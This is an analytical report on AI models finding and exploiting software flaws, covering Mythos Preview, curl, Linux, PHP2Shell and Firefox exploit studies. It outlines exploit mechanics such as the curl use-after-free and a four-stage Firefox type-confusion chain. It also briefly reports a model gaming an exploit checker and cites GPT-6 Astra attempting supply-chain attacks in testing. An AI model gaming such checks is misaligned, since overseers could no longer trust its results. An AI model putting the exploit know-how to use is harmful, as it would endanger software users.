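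In a broader internal test, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier models by running each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that fuzzes them continuously. It graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control of what the program does next at tier 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 150 to 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all on fully patched software.

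Ten successes in 7,000 attempts is about one in 700. If the earlier models had been equally good, each would have had less than one chance in 20,000 of scoring zero, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. However, the test programs have no sandbox to escape, and controlling one corresponds to the expert's fourth stage, turning a flaw into a primitive, not to a finished chain.

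### What the search cost

Anthropic made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the SACK flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

If each run costs *c* and finds a particular flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others, then finding the flaw takes 1/*p* runs on average, at an expected cost of *c*/*p*. The chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *c* is $20 and *p* is 0.001, the expected cost is $20,000, about what Anthropic spent. That budget covers 1,000 runs, so another team with the same model and budget would have missed the flaw roughly 37% of the time (0.999^1,000).

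The same arithmetic shows what happens with rarer flaws, if a run still costs $20.

| Chance that one run finds the flaw | Expected cost | Chance of finding it in 1,000 runs | Cost of a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | 63% | $60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $200,000 | 10% | $600,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $2 million | 1% | $6 million |

A buyer who pays $5 million or more for an iPhone exploit chain could afford some of the larger sums. Finding five flaws that each turned up once in 10,000 runs would cost about $1 million, excluding the cost of writing an exploit. But if the model cannot recognise a type of flaw, *p* is zero and extra runs are useless. When a search finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the model would find the flaw very rarely or never.

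One success is also weak evidence about *p*, the success rate per run. One find in 1,000 runs is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000, so the expected cost per find could be anywhere from roughly $3,600 to $800,000.

The runs also differed because each agent started from its own file, so most had little chance of finding a flaw in the SACK code. The probability *p* combines the chance that an agent looks at the right code with the chance that it then understands what is wrong. Better targeting can raise the first chance, and so cut the cost, even if the model does not improve.

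Attributing the full cost of the OpenBSD search to one flaw somewhat overstates the cost of finding it, since the same runs produced several dozen other findings. The FFmpeg search, which took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000, also found several important flaws besides the slice bug. But these figures exclude the researchers' salaries and the cost of the contractors who checked the reports.

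### Severity ratings and fixes since April

In April Anthropic had thousands of findings that it could not discuss because the software's maintainers had not yet fixed them. To show that the model's severity ratings were sound, Carlini and colleagues reported on 198 findings that human contractors had reviewed. The contractors gave the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this agreement held for the remaining findings, Anthropic had found more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities.

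Later reviews found fewer serious flaws than the model had reported. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical and that people, mostly at six outside security firms, had since assessed. The reviewers judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), published in September, compares ratings for findings in Anthropic's public ledger. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the software's maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. The samples differ, and maintainers may play down flaws in their own code, but it seems safest to discount the model's count of serious flaws by about 40%.

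Maintainers have fixed the named flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD. Becker and Martin think a fourth flaw, in a program that keeps virtual machines apart, is one that Amazon has since patched in Firecracker. Mythos Preview had not managed to write a working exploit for this fourth flaw.

Most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic has disclosed have no known fix. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 fixes. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 5,087 disclosures across 680 projects and 629 fixes, about 12% of the disclosures. These totals include vulnerabilities found by other Claude models.

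Outsiders count fewer fixes in Anthropic's own records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 of the ledger's 37,966 findings as marked fixed, and Poireault (2026) reported the same figure in the trade press, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. Anthropic has not fully reconciled its records, and the true number of fixes could be anywhere in that range or above it, since some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it.

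Anthropic attributes the low number of fixes to the time people need to check, report and repair the flaws, and says that some overworked maintainers asked it to slow down. The low number is therefore weak evidence that the findings are false. But the delay affects how valuable they are. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them, which is what one would expect of d'Antoine's half-days, flaws that other people are likely to find soon.

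### Replications with cheaper models

Several security firms soon replied that cheaper models could find the same bugs. Most of these firms sell bug-finding systems, so they benefit if customers believe the scaffold matters more than the model. Their tests differ mainly in how much of the search the firms did for the model beforehand.

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes the test that gave models the most help. His company, AISLE, gave each model the faulty function and explained its role. All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments). Only one worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, and another called the flawed code robust.

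Fort later tested six models on the FreeBSD function before and after its repair, running each model three times on each version. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but also in 12 of the 18 on the repaired one. They were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw when it was there, which makes their warnings almost useless to someone with thousands of functions to search.

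Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test in which five models each received the entire file eight times. None of the 40 runs fully identified the OpenBSD flaw. But eight attempts per model is a small sample, since a model that succeeded 31% of the time would still fail all eight about once in twenty.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test that also started from the right file, but the model first divided the file into chunks and a separate agent examined each one. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs of this test, after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, so the way the testers organised the work probably made the difference. GPT-5.4 still missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs, and neither model fully identified the FFmpeg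 flaw.

Vidoc Security paid less than $30 to scan a file, compared with Anthropic's $20,000, but Vidoc already knew which file to scan. The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 files, so scanning all of them at $30 each could cost around $1 million. Ranking the files first and scanning only the top ones would save most of that money, but might skip the vulnerable file.

Becker and Martin revealed less about where the flaws were. They ran Xint, using Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on all of OpenBSD's networking code, about 29,000 lines, and on FFmpeg's code for H.264 and a related format. Xint found both flaws. Becker and Martin chose that code because it contained the flaws, and they say Anthropic narrowed its search in the same way. Carlini and colleagues describe a broader search, in which the model ranked files across each project.

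Xint also found twelve flaws that Anthropic had not announced. These are better evidence than the reproductions, because nobody could have steered the system towards unpublished bugs. Their severity is less certain, because the paper's summary rates eleven of them high but its detailed list rates only nine that way.

Other searches for unknown bugs support the same conclusion. Provos first used his system to reproduce his own OpenBSD bug, with some manual guidance. He then used an improved version to find new flaws and bugs in four widely used projects, at $30 to $150 per investigation. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, found one that was eighteen years old.

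In *System Over Model*, Fort describes an even cheaper search. AISLE sent essentially every source file in the FreeBSD kernel to GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model, and spent less than $100 on this and related tests. Hundreds of candidate bugs passed the automatic filter. Reviewers used coding assistants to examine the top 30 to 40 and found some real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. AISLE also scanned OpenBSD's kernel, but Fort does not report finding the SACK flaw, which OpenBSD may already have fixed in the version AISLE scanned.

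The money saved by searching with a cheaper model may be spent on sorting its output. *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent rerun of AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, using models small enough to run on the author's own machine. The scanner found the FreeBSD flaw on a second attempt, but only among many false positives.

The firms are largely right about finding bugs. Publicly available models could do much of this work in April 2026 if they had a good scaffold and people to check the results, although nobody has shown one finding the OpenBSD flaw without help in choosing where to look. The firms have much less evidence on exploits, and none of these replications produced a working attack on the FreeBSD server. Carlini and colleagues say an outside company got Opus 4.6 to write one, but only with human guidance. The gap between the models was even wider on a set of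 known Firefox flaws, for which Opus 4.6 wrote two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview wrote 181.

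## What AI bug hunters sent to curl, Linux and PHP

Most of the evidence about Mythos Preview comes from companies that sell AI models or tools built on them. Open-source maintainers have to read AI-written vulnerability reports and decide which ones are true. Few of them sell AI products, and some were handling vulnerability reports long before AI wrote any.

### From false reports to real ones

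In 2025, many of the AI-written reports maintainers received described flaws that did not exist. Maintainers called these false reports "slop". Producing one takes almost no effort, but someone on the project has to read it, check the code and try to reproduce the problem in case it is real.

Bogus AI reports did more harm to smaller teams. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior of Linux's many maintainers, counted about one hallucinated security report a week, which he thought was probably not bad compared with other projects. The team behind curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data, is much smaller. The Register's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* reports that slop led that team to stop paying for vulnerability reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, writes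 on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the bounty ended in January 2026 and has not come back.

Then most of the reports started to be correct. Kroah-Hartman told The Register in March 2026 that "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". Willy Tarreau, who helps handle reports on the Linux kernel's security list, said the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, and then about ten a week over the following year, an increase he blamed entirely on slop. Since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten a day, at least ten times the original rate, and most of them were correct. The kernel team had to bring in more maintainers to cope.

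Tarreau's figures imply about seven false reports a week before the change, compared with Kroah-Hartman's one. But Kroah-Hartman was describing a particular moment in 2025, and he may have counted only reports that were entirely made up.

Curl went through the same change. Stenberg writes that slop reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. In the autumn he wrote that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. Curl was no longer paying for reports, so bounties can't explain the number. Better models are probably the main reason, although more people may also have started using them to find bugs.

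### Many people finding the same bugs

Duplicates came in along with the correct reports. Tarreau said there were now daily cases of two people with slightly different tools reporting the same bug, which had never happened before. By May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds was calling the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". According to Linux Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*, he complained that people spent all their time forwarding reports or explaining that the bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier.

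The frequent duplicates suggest that the tools keep finding a fairly small set of bugs that are easy for them, while the kernel's other flaws get much less attention. If people sent in 200 reports in a month, drawn at random from 10,000 equally findable bugs, only about two pairs would match. One match a day would imply a pool of several hundred bugs. This is a rough estimate, because some bugs are much easier to find than others and a report can also match one from months earlier.

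Such bugs are worth little to a broker. Torvalds argued that a bug found with AI is almost by definition not secret, because a hundred other people have probably found it the same way. *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* also quotes Kroah-Hartman as saying that the recent flaws were very minor. They mattered mainly on machines with untrusted users, which are no longer common. According to the same article, he had seen no real increase in the number of bugs the kernel team fixed. The team was already fixing bugs of that kind every day, so several more reports a day, many of them duplicates, made little difference to the total.

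### What curl's maintainers confirmed

Curl is a harder test of depth because any remaining bugs have already escaped many searches. It has about 176,000 lines of code and more than twenty billion installations. Researchers have fuzzed it for years and audited it several times. By May 2026, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in under a year, perhaps a dozen of them for confirmed vulnerabilities.

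Anthropic offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview, but he never received it, so somebody else ran the model on curl and sent him the results. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours on them and accepted one, at low severity (*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, daniel.haxx.se, 2026). Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing, and he saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools. He also wrote that AI tools in general are far better at finding security flaws than traditional analysers.

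His conclusion was reasonable for one scan of one project, but the scan missed some vulnerabilities. According to the report, Mythos Preview had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. By late June, curl's maintainers had accepted six new findings from AISLE and assigned them CVE numbers. According to SecurityWeek, one was a double-free, in which a program releases the same memory twice, and two were use-after-frees, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. AISLE (2026) says that one of the six is the oldest issue anyone has reported in curl. Unless the three memory errors were all in very new code, Mythos Preview had missed them.

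In September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a much more serious flaw. She had found it with the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects. Stenberg's team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. According to Stenberg, the flaw was only the third in curl that the team had rated high severity since 2021, and the first since 2023.

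The flaw is a use-after-free that affects uploads. A malicious server can interrupt an upload so that curl frees the memory holding its record of the transfer but keeps a pointer to it. When curl later shuts down, it makes a request that reveals addresses in its memory, then stores the server's reply in the freed memory. The reply can replace the address of a function that curl is about to call, letting the server run its own code on the victim's machine.

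Stenberg praised Tong's demonstration, which anyone could run. A real attack, however, needs a victim to upload a file of roughly the right size to the attacker's server. The memory must also be laid out in a way that depends on the Linux distribution and the application, and the attacker has only about 23 bytes to work with. Stenberg thinks most attempts would just crash the program, so the team did not rate the flaw critical. He doesn't know how much the model contributed to the discovery. An exploit this unreliable would be hard to sell, but the flaw is still the best evidence from curl that AI tools can find more than the easy bugs.

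OSS Scanner's next batch of reports was larger but much less serious. On 5 November, Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, rating one medium and the rest low.

| The curl team's verdict | Mythos Preview scan, May | OSS Scanner batch, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Total claimed | 5 | 45 |

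In November, 41 of the 45 reports pointed to a real defect, compared with two of the five in May. The later sample suggests that the tool had become good at finding mistakes. But only 11% of the claims were vulnerabilities, partly because curl had raised its requirements for low severity in the meantime. One report was completely wrong. It had the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

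Stenberg writes that AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, and that human reporters are too. Many of the recent reports depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. He wrote in May that no AI had yet reported a new kind of vulnerability to curl, only new instances of familiar kinds.

The reports also take a lot of human time. The November reports often came with a suggested patch, but people usually had to work out the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. Earlier in the year, the team was so tired that it refused all vulnerability reports in July except those from customers with support contracts.

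Since 26 October, curl has required researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity on a public page, where attackers can read about them weeks before the fixed version comes out. Over 90% of the reports curl has received in the last few years fall below high severity. The maintainers have in effect put a very low value on most reports, since they accept some risk from attackers in exchange for help with the work.

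Curl had published 188 CVEs by 11 May 2026, after almost thirty years of development. By the release of 14 October, the total was about 237. Only one of the roughly 49 CVEs added in those five months was rated high severity.

### PHP2Shell

A week after that curl release, the PHP project published emergency fixes for two vulnerabilities nicknamed PHP2Shell. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, including WordPress sites. The vulnerabilities let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in, or read memory that might contain passwords and keys. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

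Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026), who work for the Google-owned cloud-security company Wiz, explain the cause in *PHP2Shell*. A PHP server handles many requests one after another, and each should start from a clean state. If a request ended abruptly, for example because it ran out of memory, PHP could leave some of its internal records damaged, and a later request could then use them. An attacker could exploit this to read the server's memory or take control of the server.

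The two CVE numbers cover four exploitable bugs. Wiz used them to run code on test installations of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular systems for building websites, and to read memory regardless of which application was running. The flaws are in PHP itself, so a website could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes. Nearly every version since PHP 5.4, released in 2012, has at least one of them.

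Two teams found the problem separately. The security firm Calif found it first, in August, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Wiz found it some weeks later using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif used only generally available models and no special tooling. Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Calif sells human expertise, so it has a reason to say this, but good evidence supports the claim.

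In 2004, the researcher Stefan Esser discovered that an attacker could exploit the way PHP behaved when it reached its memory limit. According to Calif's *php2shell* (2026), he considered the flaw too dangerous to publish his exploit, and two commercial exploit vendors wrote private ones. Ryan A. mentions in *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (2026) that Esser joined Calif in spring 2026, so he was working there when Calif started its audit.

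Mihail Kirov also examined the faulty code in 2024, during an outside audit of PHP. He reported two problems in exactly that part of the engine and filed one as a crash. He writes in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that the code did not change afterwards. Two years later, by his count, three teams turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks.

This makes PHP2Shell an odd example of AI finding a hidden flaw. An expert had already noticed something wrong but missed how much an attacker could do with it. The AI tools seem to have helped most with the expert's fourth stage, turning a flaw into a primitive and then into an exploit. Tzadik and colleagues say that an exploit had to combine several flaws and fit each target's memory layout, which took repeated testing and debugging. With AI they could adapt a working exploit to several applications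 in hours. They describe the work as at the edge of what human researchers could practically do. That claim is harder to accept than the one about speed, because Esser and the two vendors managed something similar without AI in 2004, although servers had fewer mitigations then.

The human contribution was even clearer in an earlier project, in which Calif used a model to look for flaws in radare2, an open-source tool for analysing programs. The model's first findings did not work on radare2's default settings, so they posed little danger to ordinary users. A crash oracle would not have caught this problem, because it can confirm that a memory error is real but not whether anyone uses the settings that trigger it. The model found something better only after a person narrowed the question.

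Of the flaws in these projects, PHP2Shell comes closest to a high-value zero-day. Its target is extremely widely used, and the attack needs no password and no action by a victim. But a web server is easier to take over than an iPhone, because the attacker can try again after a failed attempt and doesn't have to escape anything like Safari's sandbox to steal a website's data. It is also unclear how reliably the exploit works. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers but that nobody had seen mass exploitation. Hosting companies had put protections in place by then, which may explain the absence of mass exploitation better than the difficulty of the exploit does.

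The flaws would soon have lost their value in any case. They had been in PHP for about 14 years before separate teams found them within weeks of each other, partly by using the same public model. A broker who bought them in August 2026 would have owned them for about two months.

Calif had made another PHP flaw public on 1 May 2026. Ryan A. describes it as a 21-year-old use-after-free that the company found by pairing models with human experts. It is seven years older than PHP2Shell but worth less because the exploit is local, so an attacker must already be able to run PHP code on the server. The exploit then bypasses a setting that blocks dangerous functions.

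### A criminal zero-day

Criminals can use AI tools too. In May 2026, Google reported that it had found criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed had been developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, after the password.

A bypass like this normally helps only attackers who already have the password, such as criminals with a list of stolen ones, and it gives them access to an account rather than control of a device. Brokers pay their highest prices for very different exploits. The case still matters because criminals had the exploit while the flaw was a zero-day, whereas researchers reported the flaws in curl and PHP. The bypass also probably relies on a logic flaw, which a crash oracle could not have confirmed.

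AI may be adding to an older trend of attackers exploiting flaws sooner. In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, slides by Kroah-Hartman give the average time to exploit a flaw as 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026, meaning that attacks now start, on average, before the flaw is public. Most of that drop happened by 2024, when models were much weaker.

### What the number of reports can show

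PHP2Shell led to two CVEs, and Anthropic's November email to curl led to five, all of low severity. Comparing the two projects by CVE count alone would make the email look like the bigger discovery.

The number of reports rises when more people search, when they report smaller problems or when several people report the same bug, even if models understand code no more deeply than before. The volume does show that familiar kinds of bug in open-source code have become easy to find, even in projects that experts have searched for years. Most of the people reporting bugs to curl had never reported anything to it before, which shows that this ability has spread well beyond Anthropic and its partners.

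A small number of findings is weak evidence that AI has little left to find. The May scan of curl produced few findings, but four months later Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in the project's recent history.

Finding more bugs could still increase the number of serious ones found, if a steady fraction turned out to be serious. About one in 49 of curl's findings since May has been serious, but a single case can't establish a rate, and that one probably lets an attacker cause a crash more often than take control. The serious PHP finding came from re-examining code that experts already had reason to suspect, and running a model over more files would not necessarily have produced it. All three projects also publish their source code, while an attacker targeting an iPhone has to deal with large components that Apple keeps closed.

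## Firefox: from finding bugs to exploiting them

The reports sent to curl and PHP mostly show how well AI systems find bugs, while the work on Firefox shows more clearly how well they can exploit them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried successive models on the browser, and its maker, Mozilla, rated the severity of many of the flaws the models found. Firefox is also a fairly hard target, with hundreds of millions of users and years of heavy testing by researchers.

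### Twenty-two vulnerabilities and two exploits

By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve nearly every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws, so Anthropic needed a new test. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built one from old Firefox CVEs. The next model, Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage of them. But it might have memorised those flaws, so Anthropic asked it to search the current version of Firefox instead.

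After twenty minutes, the model found a use-after-free bug in the JavaScript engine. While three researchers checked and reported it, the model produced fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla asked for all the findings, even unchecked ones. Anthropic eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports. The model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

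Carlini and colleagues say all 112 reports described real bugs, so about one real bug in five was a vulnerability. In the batch that Anthropic sent to curl in November, the share was about one in eight.

The researchers then gave Opus 4.6 the bugs it had found and asked it to exploit them. To pass, an exploit had to read a file on the test machine and write a copy of it, which JavaScript in the test environment should not be able to do. The model succeeded twice in about 350 attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Ben Asher and colleagues estimate that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

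Neither exploit would have worked against an ordinary Firefox user, because the model attacked a stripped-down version of the JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences. At best, the exploits correspond to the bottom row of Apple's price list, at $10,000.

### How one bug became an exploit

One of the two exploits used CVE-2026-2796, which Mozilla has since fixed. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what the model did.

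The flaw was in Firefox's handling of WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code inside a web page. WebAssembly code comes in modules, which can use functions from other modules or from JavaScript. Each WebAssembly function declares what types of value it accepts, such as a number or a reference to an object. To enforce these types, Firefox refuses to connect WebAssembly functions whose types don't match, and it converts values that pass between WebAssembly and JavaScript.

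To save time, Firefox discarded a certain kind of JavaScript wrapper and kept the function inside. A wrapped WebAssembly function passed the first check because Firefox treated it as JavaScript. With the wrapper gone, another part of the engine could call the function directly, without the conversion. One module could therefore pass a number that another treated as the address of an object. Security researchers call this a type confusion.

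The model turned the confusion into an exploit in four stages.

1. It learned where objects were in memory, and made the engine accept an address of its choice as an object.
2. It used the same confusion on another type of data to read memory at a chosen address.
3. It gained the ability to write to memory in much the same way.
4. It combined these primitives to run its own code and copy the file.

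Most of this was a standard plan for attacking a browser, which the model had set out near the start. It got stuck after the first stage because the usual method of gaining write access seemed to require having it already. Reusing the type confusion solved the problem.

The model also had a lot of help. It began with an input that already made the engine treat the number 4 as an address and crash, so the first stage needed only small changes. The researchers varied their hints about which code to examine. They had to tighten the automatic checker several times because the model kept finding ways to pass without a genuine exploit. The bug was probably easier to exploit than most, since it required neither a careful arrangement of memory nor a second flaw.

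Five other Claude models failed the same test. Ben Asher and colleagues are not sure why Opus 4.6 succeeded, but they suspect its persistence and programming ability helped.

### Mythos Preview's 181 exploits

A month later, Anthropic reported results on the same Firefox bugs for Mythos Preview, the model that found the OpenBSD and FFmpeg vulnerabilities. It produced working exploits 181 times. In 29 more cases it gained control of a register, the lowest of Apple's three levels of control.

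The improvement from two successes to 181 is far too large to be luck. But Carlini and colleagues don't say how many different flaws those successes involved. If the model repeatedly exploited a few convenient bugs, the result mainly shows that it could exploit those bugs reliably.

The rerun also left out the same defences as the original test, including the sandbox, so it didn't measure whether Mythos Preview can escape one. But Carlini and colleagues say the model wrote an exploit for an unnamed browser that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped two layers of sandbox.

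### Exploits built from patches

A patch shows an attacker which code was faulty. Working out the flaw by comparing the code before and after a fix is called patch diffing, and it used to take specialists days or weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do alone.

The researchers chose 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each fix, the model received the code change, Mozilla's severity rating, the name of the component, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access, and the researchers removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the bug. The model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file.

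The Windows test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. The researchers used 21 patches for local privilege escalation flaws in the Windows kernel. The model had the compiled files, an automatic reconstruction of the source code, a list of the changed functions and Microsoft's short public notice. It started as a user with few rights and had to gain full control of a Windows machine.

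| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox patches turned into a crash, out of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox patches turned into a working exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Windows patches turned into a crash, out of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows patches turned into full control | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 were about equally good at triggering the bugs, but Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting them. On Windows, Opus 4.8 sometimes managed to read and write kernel memory and locate the kernel, but it never combined these into full control. There were eight Windows flaws that only one model exploited, and it was Mythos Preview every time. If the two models had been equally likely to succeed on each of these flaws, the chance of that result would have been 1 in 256.

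Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control with one rated "unlikely."

The speed matters because a fix is often public before users have it. For the Firefox flaws in the study, the fix appeared in Mozilla's public source code a median of 19 days before the release that contained it. An attacker who builds an exploit in that gap has something close to a zero-day, because although Mozilla knows about the flaw, almost nobody has installed the fix. But such an exploit quickly loses its value, and the Firefox exploits would still need a sandbox escape.

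The Windows results are relevant to the iPhone because much of iOS is also closed-source. They show that a model can analyse a compiled kernel well enough to attack it. But the model used the patches to work out where to look, and finding a new flaw in closed software would require searching far more code.

### What the exploit benchmarks add

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two benchmarks that academic researchers built. Anthropic ran its own models, and the researchers who built ExploitBench checked Anthropic's results on that benchmark.

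ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and an automatic checker then tests for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. To reach the most advanced of these capabilities, the model has to escape V8's internal sandbox, which surrounds the memory that holds a page's objects and is separate from the sandbox around the browser's page process. Across two versions of the test, Mythos Preview ran its own code with 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model ran its own code, with two flaws, and it used a proprietary scaffold. Running code this way gives an attacker control of roughly one browser tab.

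One of these exploits is unusually good evidence of how Mythos Preview compares with experts. Specialists had published exploits for the flaw CVE-2023-6702 that worked only some of the time, but the model wrote one that worked almost every time. Reliability is a large part of what buyers pay for. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, had discussed the approach the model used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee said the model carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly" without any public description of the technique.

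ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. In the basic version, which switches off some mitigations and allows two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret on another 69 tasks without using the intended flaw. ExploitGym doesn't count these as successes, although a real attacker would not care which flaw worked.

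### Why a supplied bug is weaker evidence

A model that exploits a supplied bug skips most of the expert's first three stages, which are choosing where to look, finding the flaw and confirming it. The bug is also already known to be worth some effort. A researcher working on a new target has to decide which of many suspicious lines deserves a week of work, and most of them lead nowhere.

Suppose a model exploits 57% of the flaws it can trigger, as Mythos Preview did with the Firefox patches (8 of 14), and needs an average of 1,000 runs to find a suitable new flaw. It would need about 1,750 runs for each working exploit. Exploiting every suitable flaw it found would reduce that to 1,000 runs, while doubling the rate at which it finds flaws would reduce it to 875. Exploit benchmarks measure how often a model exploits the flaws it can trigger, but not how many runs it needs to find new ones.

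The model may also remember the answer. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases, according to Carlini and colleagues. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a clearer case, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw and then used a different known flaw that it recalled. Recalling known flaws would help an attacker facing out-of-date software, but it is poor evidence that the model could attack something unfamiliar.

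Testers can largely rule out the possibility that a model remembers a flaw from training by using recent flaws. Xiao and colleagues chose Windows flaws from after the models' training data ended, and OpenAI built an internal benchmark in the same way. Supplied bugs are also a good way to compare models on the fourth stage of the work, because every model faces the same flaws. When a model finds a new flaw but writes no exploit for it, the reason may be that the flaw is unusable.

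### GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox and Linux

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that it had trained further for security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern that it could make cyberattacks much worse if misused.

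Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and showed that 30 known bugs were more serious than previously reported. OpenAI gave Mozilla evidence, reproducible tests and proposed fixes. None of these has to be a working exploit, so the 81 flaws are mainly evidence of the model's ability to find bugs rather than exploit them.

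Still, 81 is a high number given how many flaws other models had already found. Opus 4.6 had found 14 high-severity flaws in February, and Mozilla had fixed hundreds more in the spring. New code accounts for some of the 81, but the newer model probably also found flaws that earlier ones had missed.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an autonomous system that looked for flaws in the Linux kernel, confirmed them, tried to exploit them and wrote patches. The agents reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and, for 948 of them (55%), wrote exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. With the same scaffold, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166. The newer model may have found more flaws, exploited a larger share of them, or both.

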